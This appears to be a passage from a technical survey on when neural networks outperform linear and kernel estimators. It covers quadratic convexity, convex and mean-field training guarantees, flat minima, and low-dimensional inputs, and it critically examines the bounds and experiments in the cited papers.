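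Fifteen years earlier, Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990), in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications*, had found the property that decides whether linear methods do well in this kind of problem. They call a set quadratically convex if the squared vectors (θ_1², θ_2², …) form a convex set. They consider sets that do not change when one flips the sign of any coordinate. For these, the best linear method multiplies each observation by its own factor c_i, and its risk is

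Σ_i (1 − c_i)² θ_i² + Σ_i c_i².

Because this expression is linear in the squares θ_i², averaging the squares of two vectors and taking square roots gives a vector that is no harder for the method than the harder of the two. Linear methods therefore have the same worst-case risk on a set as on its quadratic hull, which we get by averaging squares instead of the vectors themselves.

The quadratic hull can be much larger than the ordinary one. The squares of the spikes (10, 0, 0, …) and (0, 10, 0, …) average to (50, 50, 0, …), which corresponds to the vector (7.1, 7.1, 0, …). Its absolute values add up to 14.1, so it lies outside the ℓ1 ball of radius 10. Averaging the squares of the spikes in all 10,000 positions gives 0.01 in every position, which corresponds to a vector whose entries are all 0.1 and add up to 1,000. For a linear method, one spike of size 10 in an unknown position is therefore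 exactly as hard to estimate as 10,000 entries of size 0.1, each far below the noise.

The table compares four sets of possible vectors. The ℓ2 ball contains all vectors of length at most 10, and its surface contains those of length exactly 10.

| Possible vectors | Convex | Quadratically convex | Best linear risk | Risk of nonlinear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spike of size 10 | no | no | 99 | about 5 |
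| ℓ1 ball | yes | no | 99 | at most about 37 |
| ℓ2 ball | yes | yes | 99 | about 99 |
| Surface of the ℓ2 ball | no | yes | 99 | about 99 |

The set in the last row is non-convex but gives no gap. The coordinates of a random point on the surface of a ball in 10,000 dimensions behave almost like independent normal variables, for which the best predictor is linear. Non-convexity of the targets is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap.

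Donoho and colleagues prove that on quadratically convex sets the best linear risk is within 25% of the minimax risk, which is the best risk of any method. On other sets, such as the ℓp balls with p below 2, which limit the sum of |θ_i|^p, nonlinear methods can do better by an arbitrarily large factor. The survey *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) traces the result for quadratically convex sets back to Mark Pinsker, who showed in 1980 that the best linear risk over an ellipsoid asymptotically equals the minimax risk. Donoho and Johnstone (1998), in *Minimax Estimation via Wavelet Shrinkage*, extended the result for p below 2 to classes of functions, over which linear estimates cannot achieve the minimax rate.

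They also measure the difference geometrically. The difficulty of linear estimation depends on how closely a single D-dimensional subspace can approximate every member of the set. For the ℓ1 ball of radius 10, even the best subspace with D = 100 is 9.95 away from some spike. The difficulty of nonlinear estimation depends on the largest D-dimensional ball that fits inside the set. A ball of radius 10/√100 = 1 in 100 of the coordinates fits inside the ℓ1 ball.

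Parhi and Nowak's function class resembles an ℓ1 ball because it limits the sum of the absolute weights |v_k|, not the sum of their squares. Neurons overlap, unlike coordinates, so the 1990 theorem does not apply directly. Parhi and Nowak instead prove their linear bound with ridgelets, wavelets that vary in a single direction, but the mechanism is similar. A linear estimator has to allow for a crease in every position and direction at once, just as a linear shrinkage rule has to allow for a spike in every coordinate.

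A method that responds nonlinearly to the labels can still fail on these sets. Aolaritei and colleagues study least squares over an ℓp ball, which replaces the observed vector with the closest point in the ball. When p is a fixed number between 1 and 2, this method is suboptimal at essentially all the noise levels where linear methods are suboptimal. In a simulation with p = 1.5 and a single spike, its error did not vanish as the dimension grew, whereas soft thresholding followed the minimax rate. At p = 1, the case closest to networks with bounded total weight, least squares is optimal up to a constant. Linear methods are near-optimal when the noise is tiny, because they can keep every observation, and when it is very large, because they can guess zero.

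### Convex training with unlimited width

Even if the targets need not be non-convex, the training loss might have to be. For ReLU networks, weight decay connects the non-convex loss to a convex problem. Multiplying a neuron's hidden weights w and offset by a positive number and dividing its output weight v by the same number leaves its output unchanged. Among these rescaled versions, the penalty (v² + ‖w‖²)/2 is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals |v|·‖w‖. For example, the penalty is 8.5 when v = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, but rescaling both to 2 lowers it to 4. At the minimum, weight decay therefore acts like an ℓ1 penalty, growing in proportion to each neuron's size |v|·‖w‖ rather than the square of its size.

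Parhi and Nowak use this to show that if the network has at least about n neurons, the global minimum of its non-convex training loss also solves a convex problem. That problem is to find a function in the variation space that minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the total weight.

The same calculation qualifies Suzuki and Akiyama's claim that networks can outperform kernel methods without a penalty that favours sparsity. The claim holds for the sigmoid networks in their proof, since sigmoids do not allow this rescaling. But in their later work on ReLU teacher networks, Akiyama and Suzuki note that their weight decay is essentially the same as such a penalty.

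Bach (2017), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, starts from the convex problem. Imagine a network that contains every possible neuron from the start, each with its own output weight. Training changes only the output weights, so the predictions are linear in them and the loss is convex. What matters then is the penalty:

- Penalising the squares of the output weights gives a kernel method, the same one that results from random frozen neurons when their number goes to infinity.
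- Penalising their absolute values gives the variation norm, which is the smallest total weight that can represent the function.

Suppose the target is one of M candidate neurons, and the predictor is the average over the candidates of p_v times neuron v. To match the target, the predictor has to set p_v = M for the right neuron and 0 for the others. The average of |p_v| is then 1 for every M, while the average of p_v² is M, which grows without bound as candidates are added. A single neuron therefore has a variation norm of at most 1, but in general it does not belong to the kernel's function space.

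Bach proves that the estimator with the absolute-value penalty adapts to several kinds of structure that need not be specified in advance. For a target that has a bounded slope and depends only on an s-dimensional projection of the input, his bound is of order √d · n^(-1/(s+3)), up to logarithms, for losses such as the absolute error. Without such structure, the bound is n^(-1/(d+3)). With d = 100 and s = 2, the exponent changes from -1/103 to -1/5, so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of 2^103 times. These upper bounds may be loose, but they still show that a convex training problem can select features, which the kernel version cannot do.

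### The cost of adding a neuron

The convex problem has infinitely many unknowns. With n training examples, some solution uses at most n neurons, but nobody knows in advance which ones. In kernel regression, the solution combines n functions that are known from the start, one for each training input.

Bach builds up the solution with the conditional gradient method, also called Frank-Wolfe:

1. Compute how the loss would change with each prediction. For the squared error this gives the residuals, up to a constant.
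2. Search all possible neurons for the one whose output has the largest correlation, positive or negative, with these numbers.
3. Move the predictor a fraction 2/(t+1) of the way towards that neuron, scaled to the full weight budget, where t is the number of the round.

For smooth losses, the training loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, and the bound contains no factor that grows exponentially with d. The difficulty is all in step 2, because the correlation is not a concave function of the neuron's weights. For neurons that output 1 or 0, the search amounts to finding the hyperplane that best separates two groups of points. This is NP-hard, meaning that most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. It is even NP-hard to distinguish data that some hyperplane separates almost perfectly from data on which every hyperplane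 does hardly better than chance, so finding an approximate answer with a guaranteed ratio is NP-hard too. Bach notes that the search is also NP-hard for ReLU neurons.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and a learner might not need to solve the search problem exactly. Bach tried convex relaxations, which replace the hard search with an easier one over a larger set. They run in polynomial time, but his guarantee for them requires a number of samples exponential in d. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm avoids exponential sample sizes.

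The cosine targets of Damian and colleagues, which efficient statistical query algorithms cannot learn, suggest that the answer is no for some classes. The total weight of each target grows like the square of its frequency, so it is only about √d over the range where u·x usually falls. A polynomial number of samples should therefore be enough for the convex estimator.

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen removed the infinite list of neurons by writing the training problem as a finite convex program. A ReLU neuron is active for some training inputs and inactive for the rest, and once this pattern is fixed, the neuron's outputs on those inputs are linear in its weights. Pilanci and Ergen list all the patterns that a hyperplane can produce and give each one two weight vectors, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for neurons with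 negative output weights. Linear constraints ensure that each vector produces its pattern, and the penalty is the sum of the vectors' lengths, which drives most of them to zero. The solution gives a globally optimal two-layer network, provided the network is wide enough.

The number of patterns limits the method. For n inputs in general position and neurons without offsets, there are

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

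of them, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For 1,000 inputs this is 2,000 patterns in two dimensions, about a million in three and about 5 × 10^21 in ten. The program is polynomial in n for a fixed d, but the power grows with d. (If the inputs lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces d.) The curse of dimensionality thus returns as computing time, even though the problem is convex and its solution generalises well.

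### Gradient descent with infinitely many neurons

Standard training moves existing neurons, which avoids both the long list of patterns and the global search. Its guarantees are generally weak. Bach's lecture slides *Gradient descent on infinitely wide neural networks* list local minima, plateaux and bad initialisation among the possible problems, and the generic theorems guarantee only a stationary point or a local minimum.

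In 2018, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that, under technical conditions, if gradient descent on an infinitely wide ReLU-type network converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the initial neurons cover all directions. The loss is convex in the distribution of neurons over all possible weights, but gradient descent can only shift each neuron a little at a time. It could otherwise stop at a distribution that a new neuron in some distant, empty region would improve. The initial coverage prevents this because the movement of the neurons preserves it. If some direction could still lower the loss, the neurons near it would keep growing, and training would not have converged.

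Because their scaling differs from the lazy regime's, the hidden weights move, and with weight decay the limit is the convex problem with the absolute-value penalty. The theorem gives neither the required width nor the training time, however, and covering all directions can take a very wide network. For every direction to have a neuron within 30 degrees, a network needs at least about 1,000 neurons in ten dimensions and at least 10^30 in a hundred. Akiyama and Suzuki point out that the known bounds on training time for this approach are exponential in the worst case. Their earlier proof for ReLU teachers, which used a sparse penalty and no added noise, required a width exponential in the dimension. A later proof with added noise avoided the extra width but required exponentially many samples.

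These theorems assume that neurons can find the right directions only by starting near them. Gradient descent can also turn distant neurons towards those directions when the labels provide a signal that far away. For y = x_1x_2 in 1,000 dimensions, no neuron starts near the relevant plane, yet one large gradient step turns all of them towards it. This step is a local version of the search in Bach's step 2, because it moves each neuron in the direction that most increases its correlation with the residuals. For a parity of several bits, this correlation is almost flat around a typical starting point, so it provides almost no information about which way to move.

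## Whether ordinary training reaches the solutions the theorems assume

The error bounds that favour networks apply to particular solutions, such as a student whose neurons match the teacher's or the global minimum of a loss with weight decay. These bounds are useful only if training reaches those solutions in a reasonable time. Some proofs allow training to take exponentially many steps. Others add noise, freeze layers or clip weights in ways that practitioners do not.

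### The running time of noisy gradient descent

The error bound of Suzuki and Akiyama has an extra term for unfinished training. After k steps of size η it is of order

exp(−Ληk) + (√β/Λ)·η^(1/2−a),

where β is the inverse temperature, a is any small positive number and Λ is the spectral gap, which measures how fast the noisy process forgets its starting point. (The proof uses two closely related gaps, treated here as one.) More steps reduce only the first part, and smaller steps are needed to reduce the second. Making both small takes a step size below about Λ² and therefore more than 1/Λ³ steps.

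The gap shrinks exponentially as β grows. If a barrier of height h in the loss separates the weights from a better region, noise typically takes about e^(βh) time to carry them across. Suzuki and Akiyama set β to n/(2U²), where U bounds the label noise. For 1,000 samples and U = 1, β is 500, and crossing a barrier of height 0.1 takes about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, units of time. They acknowledge that the computation required could be exponential in the sample size.

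A smaller β makes barriers easier to cross but leaves the weights more spread out around good solutions. The general bound contains the terms λ^(-1/(2(α₁+1)))/β and λ^(γ/(α₁+1)), where λ is the strength of the weight penalty. For any λ, at least one of them is of order β^(-2γ/(2γ+1)) or larger. For the running time to stay polynomial in the number of samples n, β can grow only like log n, so the bound falls only like a power of 1/log n. With β = log n and γ = 3, going from a million samples to a trillion lowers β^(-2γ/(2γ+1)) from about 0.10 to 0.06. The fast rate that beats linear estimators is therefore proved only for training that may take exponentially long.

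Earlier analyses of such noisy training in finite dimensions had bounds that worsened exponentially with the number of weights. In this proof, the penalty holds the later neurons close to zero, and the constants do not depend on the network's width.

### Thresholds in the ReLU theorem

The two-phase algorithm of Akiyama and Suzuki keeps β independent of n. Noise only has to bring the student's loss to within a fixed threshold ε₀ of the minimum. Gradient descent without noise then finishes the job in a number of steps that grows like log n. They describe the running time as polynomial, which is correct if d and the number of neurons m are fixed. It is not polynomial in d or m, because the theorem requires

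n ≥ λ ε₀^(-3) exp(m²/ε₀)

samples and about

λ^(-2) β^(-1) exp(m²β)

noisy steps, with λ = ε₀/d and β of order d/ε₀. The threshold ε₀ is 1/d times a factor that depends on m and on how close the teacher's weight vectors are to linear dependence. According to the proof, this factor shrinks as m grows. The table generously sets it to 1 and ignores the remaining constants.

| Inputs d | Neurons m | Samples required | Noisy steps required |
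|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6,000 | 4 × 10^7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 × 10^18 | 10^176 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^435 | 10^4345 |

The last row is the setting of Akiyama and Suzuki's experiment, which used the values λ = 0.01 and β = 100 that these formulas give, with 1,000 samples and 1,000 noisy steps. At these values, even with unlimited samples and steps, the theorem would guarantee only that the noisy phase ends within about 9 of the minimum loss, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.17. With 1,000 samples, the bound is many orders of magnitude larger. Their analysis of the second phase, taken from earlier work on Gaussian inputs, also requires on the order of m⁹d samples, or 10^10 here.

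The exponentials come from a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition on the distribution that the noisy weights settle into. It requires that any other distribution of the weights be under pressure to move towards this one, with a strength of at least α. A large α rules out deep traps. The weight penalty alone would give a Gaussian distribution, which satisfies the condition with a good α. The data then multiply the Gaussian density by exp(−β × error). By a principle due to Richard Holley and Daniel Stroock, a factor between e^(-B) and e^B lowers α by at most e^(-4B). Here B is 2βm²R⁴, where R is the limit at which the algorithm clips each weight, and so

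α = 2βλ exp(−8βm²R⁴).

This is a worst-case estimate because it uses only the size of the error, not its shape. The true α may be much larger, and the experiment suggests that training can succeed long before the theorem applies. But the 1/n rate is proved only beyond the threshold. Averaging the labels in small cubes is a crude linear estimator, yet with 10^435 samples in ten dimensions its excess risk would already be about 10^(-72). The theorem therefore proves the student's advantage only where this estimator is already almost perfect.

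### Mean-field Langevin dynamics

With a very wide network, noise can search over distributions of neurons. The network's output is the average of its m neurons,

f̂(x) = (1/m) Σ_j Ψ(x; w_j),

and each neuron follows noisy gradient descent. As m grows, the cloud of neurons behaves like a smooth probability distribution μ that evolves without randomness. The output is linear in μ, so the loss is convex in μ, as in the theorem of Chizat and Bach. The noise adds a penalty of 1/β times the negative entropy of μ, which discourages the neurons from crowding together. Theorists call this process mean-field Langevin dynamics.

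Chizat and Bach's theorem gives no training time, but here the distance to the minimum of the penalised loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2αt/β). This holds if the log-Sobolev inequality, with constant α, applies throughout training to the density proportional to

exp(−β × J′(w)),

where J′(w) is the rate at which the loss would change if one added neurons with weights w. A convex loss in μ is thus not enough for fast training, because each neuron still has to move through the landscape J′, which can have traps.

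Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, apply mean-field Langevin dynamics to multi-index targets with a fixed number of relevant directions. The inputs don't have to be Gaussian or vary equally in all directions, as long as extreme values are rare. The number of samples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, whatever the information or generative exponent. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the effective dimension is about the input dimension d. For the link z²·exp(−z²) and inputs that vary equally in all 1,000 dimensions, that means a few thousand samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, instead of the 10^9 that the network of Lee and colleagues needs.

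Training time may grow exponentially with the effective dimension d in the worst case. To represent the target, the neurons have to concentrate around the relevant directions, which reduces their entropy by an amount proportional to d. So β must also grow in proportion to d, or the entropy penalty would outweigh the data. The Holley–Stroock estimate of α then shrinks like e^(-cd) for some constant c. With c = 1 and d = 1,000, the estimated training time is about 10^434. An exhaustive search over directions also takes time exponential in d, so this theorem gives gradient training the sample size of an exhaustive search with a similar kind of running time. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the lower bounds for fast algorithms.

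The effective dimension is roughly the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along the relevant directions. If one relevant direction has variance 1 and the other 999 directions have variance 0.01, the effective dimension is about 11. The exponential is then manageable, since e^11 is about 60,000, but this depends on the inputs varying most along the relevant direction. If the two variances were swapped, the effective dimension would be about 100,000, far more than d = 1,000.

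Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also study confining the weights to a curved surface, such as a sphere, to make the training time polynomial in d. On a sphere in d dimensions, the curvature makes noise mix the neurons at a rate proportional to d, which can offset a β of order d. They give assumptions under which the time is then polynomial, and show that similar assumptions in flat space lead to exponential time. They call this a first step, and it does not give polynomial time for every multi-index target.

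Later work has not removed the difficulty. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) still gets its log-Sobolev constant from the Holley–Stroock principle, which gives an exponentially bad constant when the noise is weak. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) avoids log-Sobolev inequalities for deep networks by using a lower bound on the neural tangent kernel that holds throughout noisy training. This guarantees progress on the training loss, but showing that the excess risk is small requires a separate argument.

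### Flat minima without weight decay

Ordinary training usually adds no Gaussian noise, and some practitioners also omit weight decay. An old idea is that gradient descent needs neither, because it settles only in flat regions of the loss, where solutions predict well on new data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) examine this idea for wide two-layer ReLU networks in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*.

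Suppose the loss near a minimum has curvature c in some direction, and the weights are off by δ in that direction. A gradient step of size η changes the error to (1 − ηc)δ, which grows in magnitude with each step if c exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent can therefore stay only at minima where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η, which are called stable minima. This limit is about 2.2 for a step size of 0.9 and 200 for a step size of 0.01. In practice, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η during training and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability.

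For inputs in the unit ball, Liang and colleagues prove that every network within this limit satisfies

Σ_k |v_k|·‖w_k‖·g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + 2√(2L),

where L is the training loss (half the mean squared error), v_k and w_k are the output and hidden weights of neuron k, and g_k depends on the inputs that activate it. Weight decay controls the same sum without the factors g_k. Each g_k is roughly the square of the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, times the average amount by which they exceed its threshold. (If the inputs on the other side of the threshold give a smaller value, that value counts.) The share matters because a neuron adds to the curvature only through the examples that activate it. A neuron that fires on 1% of the inputs can have a weight thousands of times larger than one that fires on half of them.

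Such neurons are easy to build in high dimension. If the inputs are uniform in the unit ball, a neuron whose threshold is at distance 1 − ε from the centre fires only in a thin cap of height ε. The cap contains a fraction of about ε^((d+1)/2) of the inputs, so g is about ε^(d+2).

These caps also lead to the lower bound. About ε^(-(d−1)/2) of them fit around the ball without overlapping. If ε = n^(-2/(d+1)), each contains about one training example. Now let the target have a neuron of height 1 in some of the caps and be zero in the rest. One noisy label per cap is not enough to tell which caps have a neuron, so any method makes errors of constant size in a constant fraction of them. Together the caps cover a share of about ε of the ball, so the excess risk is at least of order

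n^(-2/(d+1)).

The weighted sum for such a target is about ε^((d+3)/2), far below the limit. Without the factors g_k, the sum would be very large, so weight decay rules these targets out. The lower bound is close to n^(-2/(d+2)), the classical rate for targets with a bounded slope and no other structure.

The table gives the exponent of n for each kind of control, and a larger exponent means faster learning. For weight decay, the exponent comes from the rate that Parhi and Nowak proved for the global minimum.

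| Dimension d | Weight decay | Flatness alone, proved guarantee | Flatness alone, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The guarantee for flat solutions applies to the error at the training inputs and assumes that the network fits each label at least as closely as the true target does.

The lower bound concerns the hardest targets that flat networks can represent. It shows that flatness is too weak a restriction to escape the curse, but it does not show that gradient descent will choose a bad flat solution for an easy target. Liang and colleagues tested this by training 2,048 neurons on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with label noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, the curvature oscillated around 2.2, and each neuron fired on at most about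 10% of the data while its weights stayed large, which they call neural shattering. The mean squared error was 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, all neurons remained active and the error was 0.055.

The paper labels both figures as training error, but they make sense only as distances from the noise-free target at the training inputs. A network that reproduces the noise has an error of about 1, the noise variance. The target's variance is 1/12, or 0.083, so the network without weight decay had 13 times the error of always predicting zero. The network with weight decay did only moderately better than predicting zero, while plain linear regression would have an error of about 0.02.

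The two runs also differ in step size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of weight decay. The theory predicts that a smaller step makes overfitting easier because it allows more curvature, but a short run with small steps can also stop before it fits the noise. In other experiments in five dimensions, large steps gave worse results than small ones, so a large step size is at least not a substitute for weight decay.

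A second set of experiments measured how fast the error falls as the dataset grows from 32 to 512 examples. Without weight decay, the fitted exponent dropped to about 0.1 in five dimensions, close to the proved guarantee. With weight decay, it stayed above 0.5, but the runs with weight decay again also used a smaller step size.

### Inputs that are hard to isolate

How severe the curse is for flat solutions depends on how easily a neuron can separate a few examples from the rest. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a theory of data geometry. It defines the depth of a point as the smallest share of the data that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side. A neuron whose threshold crosses a region of depth at least 0.1 must have at least 10% of the data on each side, so flatness limits its weight. Near the edge of the data,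 flatness has little effect, and the bound there depends only on how much of the data lies in that region. The results hold for any network below the curvature limit, whether or not training has converged.

If the inputs lie in a union of m-dimensional balls inside the d-dimensional space, the generalisation gap of every such network is at most of order n^(-1/(2m+4)), up to logarithms. This bound grows at most polynomially with the number of balls. For inputs uniform in the full ball, the corresponding bound is n^(-1/(2d+2)). With d = 100 and m = 2, halving the bound takes 256 times as much data, compared with 6 × 10^60 times for the full ball. In synthetic experiments, the performance of gradient descent also depended on m rather than d.

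The bounds get worse as more of the data lies near the surface of the ball, and if all inputs lie exactly on the sphere, flat networks can fit any labels perfectly. Such a network can give each training example its own neuron that fires on that example alone. Each neuron then fires on 1/n of the data, so it contributes only about 1.4·|y_i|/n² to the weighted sum. For 1,000 examples with labels of size 1, the total is 0.0014, below the 0.61 that a step size of 0.9 allows.

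Many of the theorems about hidden directions assume Gaussian or spherical inputs, and Gaussian inputs in high dimension lie close to a sphere. For such data, flatness does little to keep a network from memorising noise, so weight decay, early stopping or a limited width has to do so.

### Matched widths, separate layers and clipped weights

The teacher-student theorem of Akiyama and Suzuki requires the student to have exactly as many neurons as the teacher. This number is at most d, so the student cannot give each of its n examples a neuron of its own. In practice nobody knows the right width. Even when the two widths are equal, gradient descent often ends in a poor local minimum, as Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found in 2018. With Gilad Yehudai, they later showed that extra neurons can turn these minima into saddle points, but this does not prove that gradient descent reaches the global minimum.

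Akiyama and Suzuki studied wider students in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). Their theorem requires exponentially many student neurons, noiseless labels, orthogonal teacher neurons and step sizes that depend on each neuron's size. Neither theorem covers noisy labels and a student, say, ten times as wide as the teacher, which is closer to ordinary practice.

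Most proofs about learning hidden directions assume that the layers are trained separately. If the output stays close to zero while the hidden weights move, the gradient of each neuron depends on the labels and its own weights but not on the other neurons, so one can analyse the neurons one at a time. In joint training, each neuron's update changes the errors that determine the other neurons' gradients, and the proofs do not cover this interaction. The evidence that it does little harm comes from experiments with small networks and at most a few hundred input dimensions.

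Freezing the output weights throughout training can be less restrictive than it looks. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues fix them at 1 and −1 and penalise the squared length of the hidden weights. Suppose the target needs neurons in several directions with total strengths c_1, c_2, …. If a share p_j of the neurons points in direction j, each must have length c_j/p_j, and the penalty is the sum of c_j²/p_j. Its minimum is (c_1 + c_2 + …)², reached when the shares are proportional to the strengths. The penalty thus acts on the total weight of the neurons, as weight decay on both layers does. However, the neurons must move between directions to reach these shares, which can take exponentially long.

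Clipping the weights matters more to the proofs than to training. Suzuki and Akiyama describe it as a technical device that better theory should make unnecessary, since the weights rarely grow large in practice. But the Holley–Stroock estimate needs a bounded loss, and in the two-phase theorem the clipping limit R provides the bound. Doubling R multiplies the exponent in α by 16. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues instead use a version of the ReLU that levels off at a maximum value. An ordinary ReLU network has no such bound, so this argument doesn't give it even an exponential guarantee.

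## What happens when the inputs are themselves low-dimensional

Most theorems that separate networks from kernels assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, but real inputs rarely do. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs differ mostly in their broad patterns of light and dark, and much of what a photograph shows can be recognised from these patterns. When the inputs vary mostly along the directions that matter for the target, a kernel method needs far fewer samples, and much of the network's advantage can disappear.

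### The spiked covariates model

By 2020, several experiments had found that kernels came close to networks on image datasets, although theorems for evenly spread inputs gave kernels a large disadvantage. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proposed a model that accounts for both findings. The inputs have variance r² in each of d₀ signal directions and variance 1 in each of the other d − d₀ directions, and the target depends only on the signal directions. (In this section d₀ is the relevant dimension and r² is a ratio of variances.) Their theorem for kernel ridge regression is the degree-by-degree barrier for evenly spread inputs, with the ambient dimension d replaced by an effective dimension

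d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

If n is well above d_eff^ℓ and well below d_eff^(ℓ+1), a rotation-invariant kernel learns the part of the target of degree at most ℓ and almost nothing else.

The formula follows from expanding the kernel. A rotation-invariant kernel is roughly a power series in x·x′/L, where L is the squared length of the inputs, about the larger of d₀r² and d. A product of ℓ signal coordinates has a weight of about (r²/L)^ℓ = d_eff^(-ℓ) in this series. The terms of very high degree act like an extra ridge penalty of constant size. With n samples, the kernel can fit the product only if n·d_eff^(-ℓ) exceeds that penalty, so n must be at least about d_eff^ℓ. The effective dimension is the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along one relevant direction, as in the mean-field Langevin result of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues.

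The table gives the kernel's requirements for d = 10,000 and d₀ = 100, ignoring constants.

| Variance ratio r² | Share of variance in signal directions | Effective dimension | Samples, quadratic target | Samples, cubic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 10^8 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 9% | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 100 | 10^4 | 10^6 |

The benefit stops growing at r² = 100, where the signal directions together vary as much as the other 9,900. From there on, the kernel does as well as it would if the signal directions were known in advance. A ratio that stays constant as d grows does not change the exponents, because the effective dimension remains proportional to d.

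Ghorbani and colleagues prove that a network with slightly more than d₀ neurons can represent a quadratic target, whatever the variance ratio, whereas a lazy network with random hidden weights needs slightly more than d_eff neurons. They don't prove that gradient descent finds the right weights. At r² = 1, a network that learns features would also need about 10^6 samples to locate the 100 directions, which is still a hundred times fewer than the kernel needs.

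Their simulations used 1,024 input dimensions, 16 signal directions, up to 100,000 training samples, and a target made of a quadratic, a cubic and a quartic part of equal size. As the signal variance rose, the effective dimension d_eff fell from 1,024 to 16, and the error of the kernel method fell with it. When they plotted the error against log n divided by log d_eff, the curves for different variance ratios nearly coincided. A network with 4,096 neurons had a much lower error that depended less on the variance ratio, but its error also rose when the signal directions stood out less. Their representation theorem does not explain that dependence, and they left it for further study.

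### Noise in the high frequencies of images

Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, each a 28-by-28 greyscale image (d = 784). They wrote each image as a sum of wave patterns and added noise to the high-frequency ones, in both the training and the test images. The frequencies they left alone contain over 95% of the variation in the data, so the noise hides little that helps to identify the clothing, but it spreads the inputs more evenly over all directions.

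The paper compares a two-layer ReLU network with 4,096 neurons, its lazy version, a random feature model with about as many trainable weights, the two corresponding kernel methods, and linear and quadratic regression. On clean images, all except linear regression had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, the random feature model, the lazy network and the kernels lost accuracy quickly. The trained network also lost accuracy but stayed well ahead of them. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves, roughly between 82% and 92%.

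At the highest noise level, the noise in each image had nine times the energy of the image itself. The filter's definition implies that this noise covered about 600 of the 784 frequencies, so it added about 1.5% of the image's energy to each. The roughly 180 untouched frequencies carried about 0.5% each on average, so only the strongest of them still had more energy than the noisy ones. In the model's terms, the variance ratio had dropped and the effective dimension had risen.

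They repeated the test on greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and this time they report the gap. The network was more accurate than the neural tangent kernel by 0.6 percentage points on clean images and by 4.5 points at the highest noise level. With 2,000 test images, the first gap is about 12 images, which is within the range of chance, and the second is about 90. They chose the strength of the weight penalty by test performance, which can slightly inflate every method's accuracy but is unlikely to produce a gap that widens steadily with the noise.

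These experiments support the view that kernels do well on clean images because the useful directions also have the most variance. Spreading the variance out hurt the kernels more than the network, even though the low-frequency content remained.

### Inputs on a curved surface

Inputs can be low-dimensional even when their variation is spread across many straight directions. For example, photographs of one object from every angle around it form a curve in the space of all images. The curve may bend through hundreds of dimensions, but a single number, the angle, determines each photograph's position on it.

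Simple estimators adapt to such a surface. Consider the method that averages labels within small cubes of side h. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension ϱ, only about h^(-ϱ) cubes contain data, instead of h^(-d), and each of them holds about n·h^ϱ samples. Balancing the two errors as before gives a rate of n^(-2/(2+ϱ)) for targets with bounded slope. In *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, Bickel and Li (2007) proved that a standard method, which fits a low-degree polynomial to the training points around each new input, reaches the optimal rate for the dimension of the surface without trying to find the surface. The weights this method gives to the labels do not depend on the labels themselves, so it is a linear estimator.

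Hamm and Steinwart (2020), in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines*, proved the same for kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel. They measure the inputs by their box-counting dimension. A set has dimension ϱ in this sense if covering it with boxes of side ε takes about ε^(-ϱ) boxes. The set need not be smooth, and ϱ need not be a whole number. The Lorenz attractor, a fractal that arises from a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, lies in three dimensions and has a box-counting dimension of about 1.98. For targets with α derivatives, the excess risk is at most of order

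n^(-2α/(2α+ϱ)),

up to logarithmic factors. With α = 1, ϱ = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is 0.5 instead of 0.02. An earlier bound for smooth surfaces had an exponent of only 1/16 in this case.

The best bandwidth and penalty depend on ϱ and α, which are unknown in practice, but Hamm and Steinwart show that choosing both on held-out data achieves the same rate. Tuning the bandwidth hardly helps a Gaussian kernel when the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. It is enough when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, because they fill so little of the space that each point still has neighbours within a narrow bandwidth.

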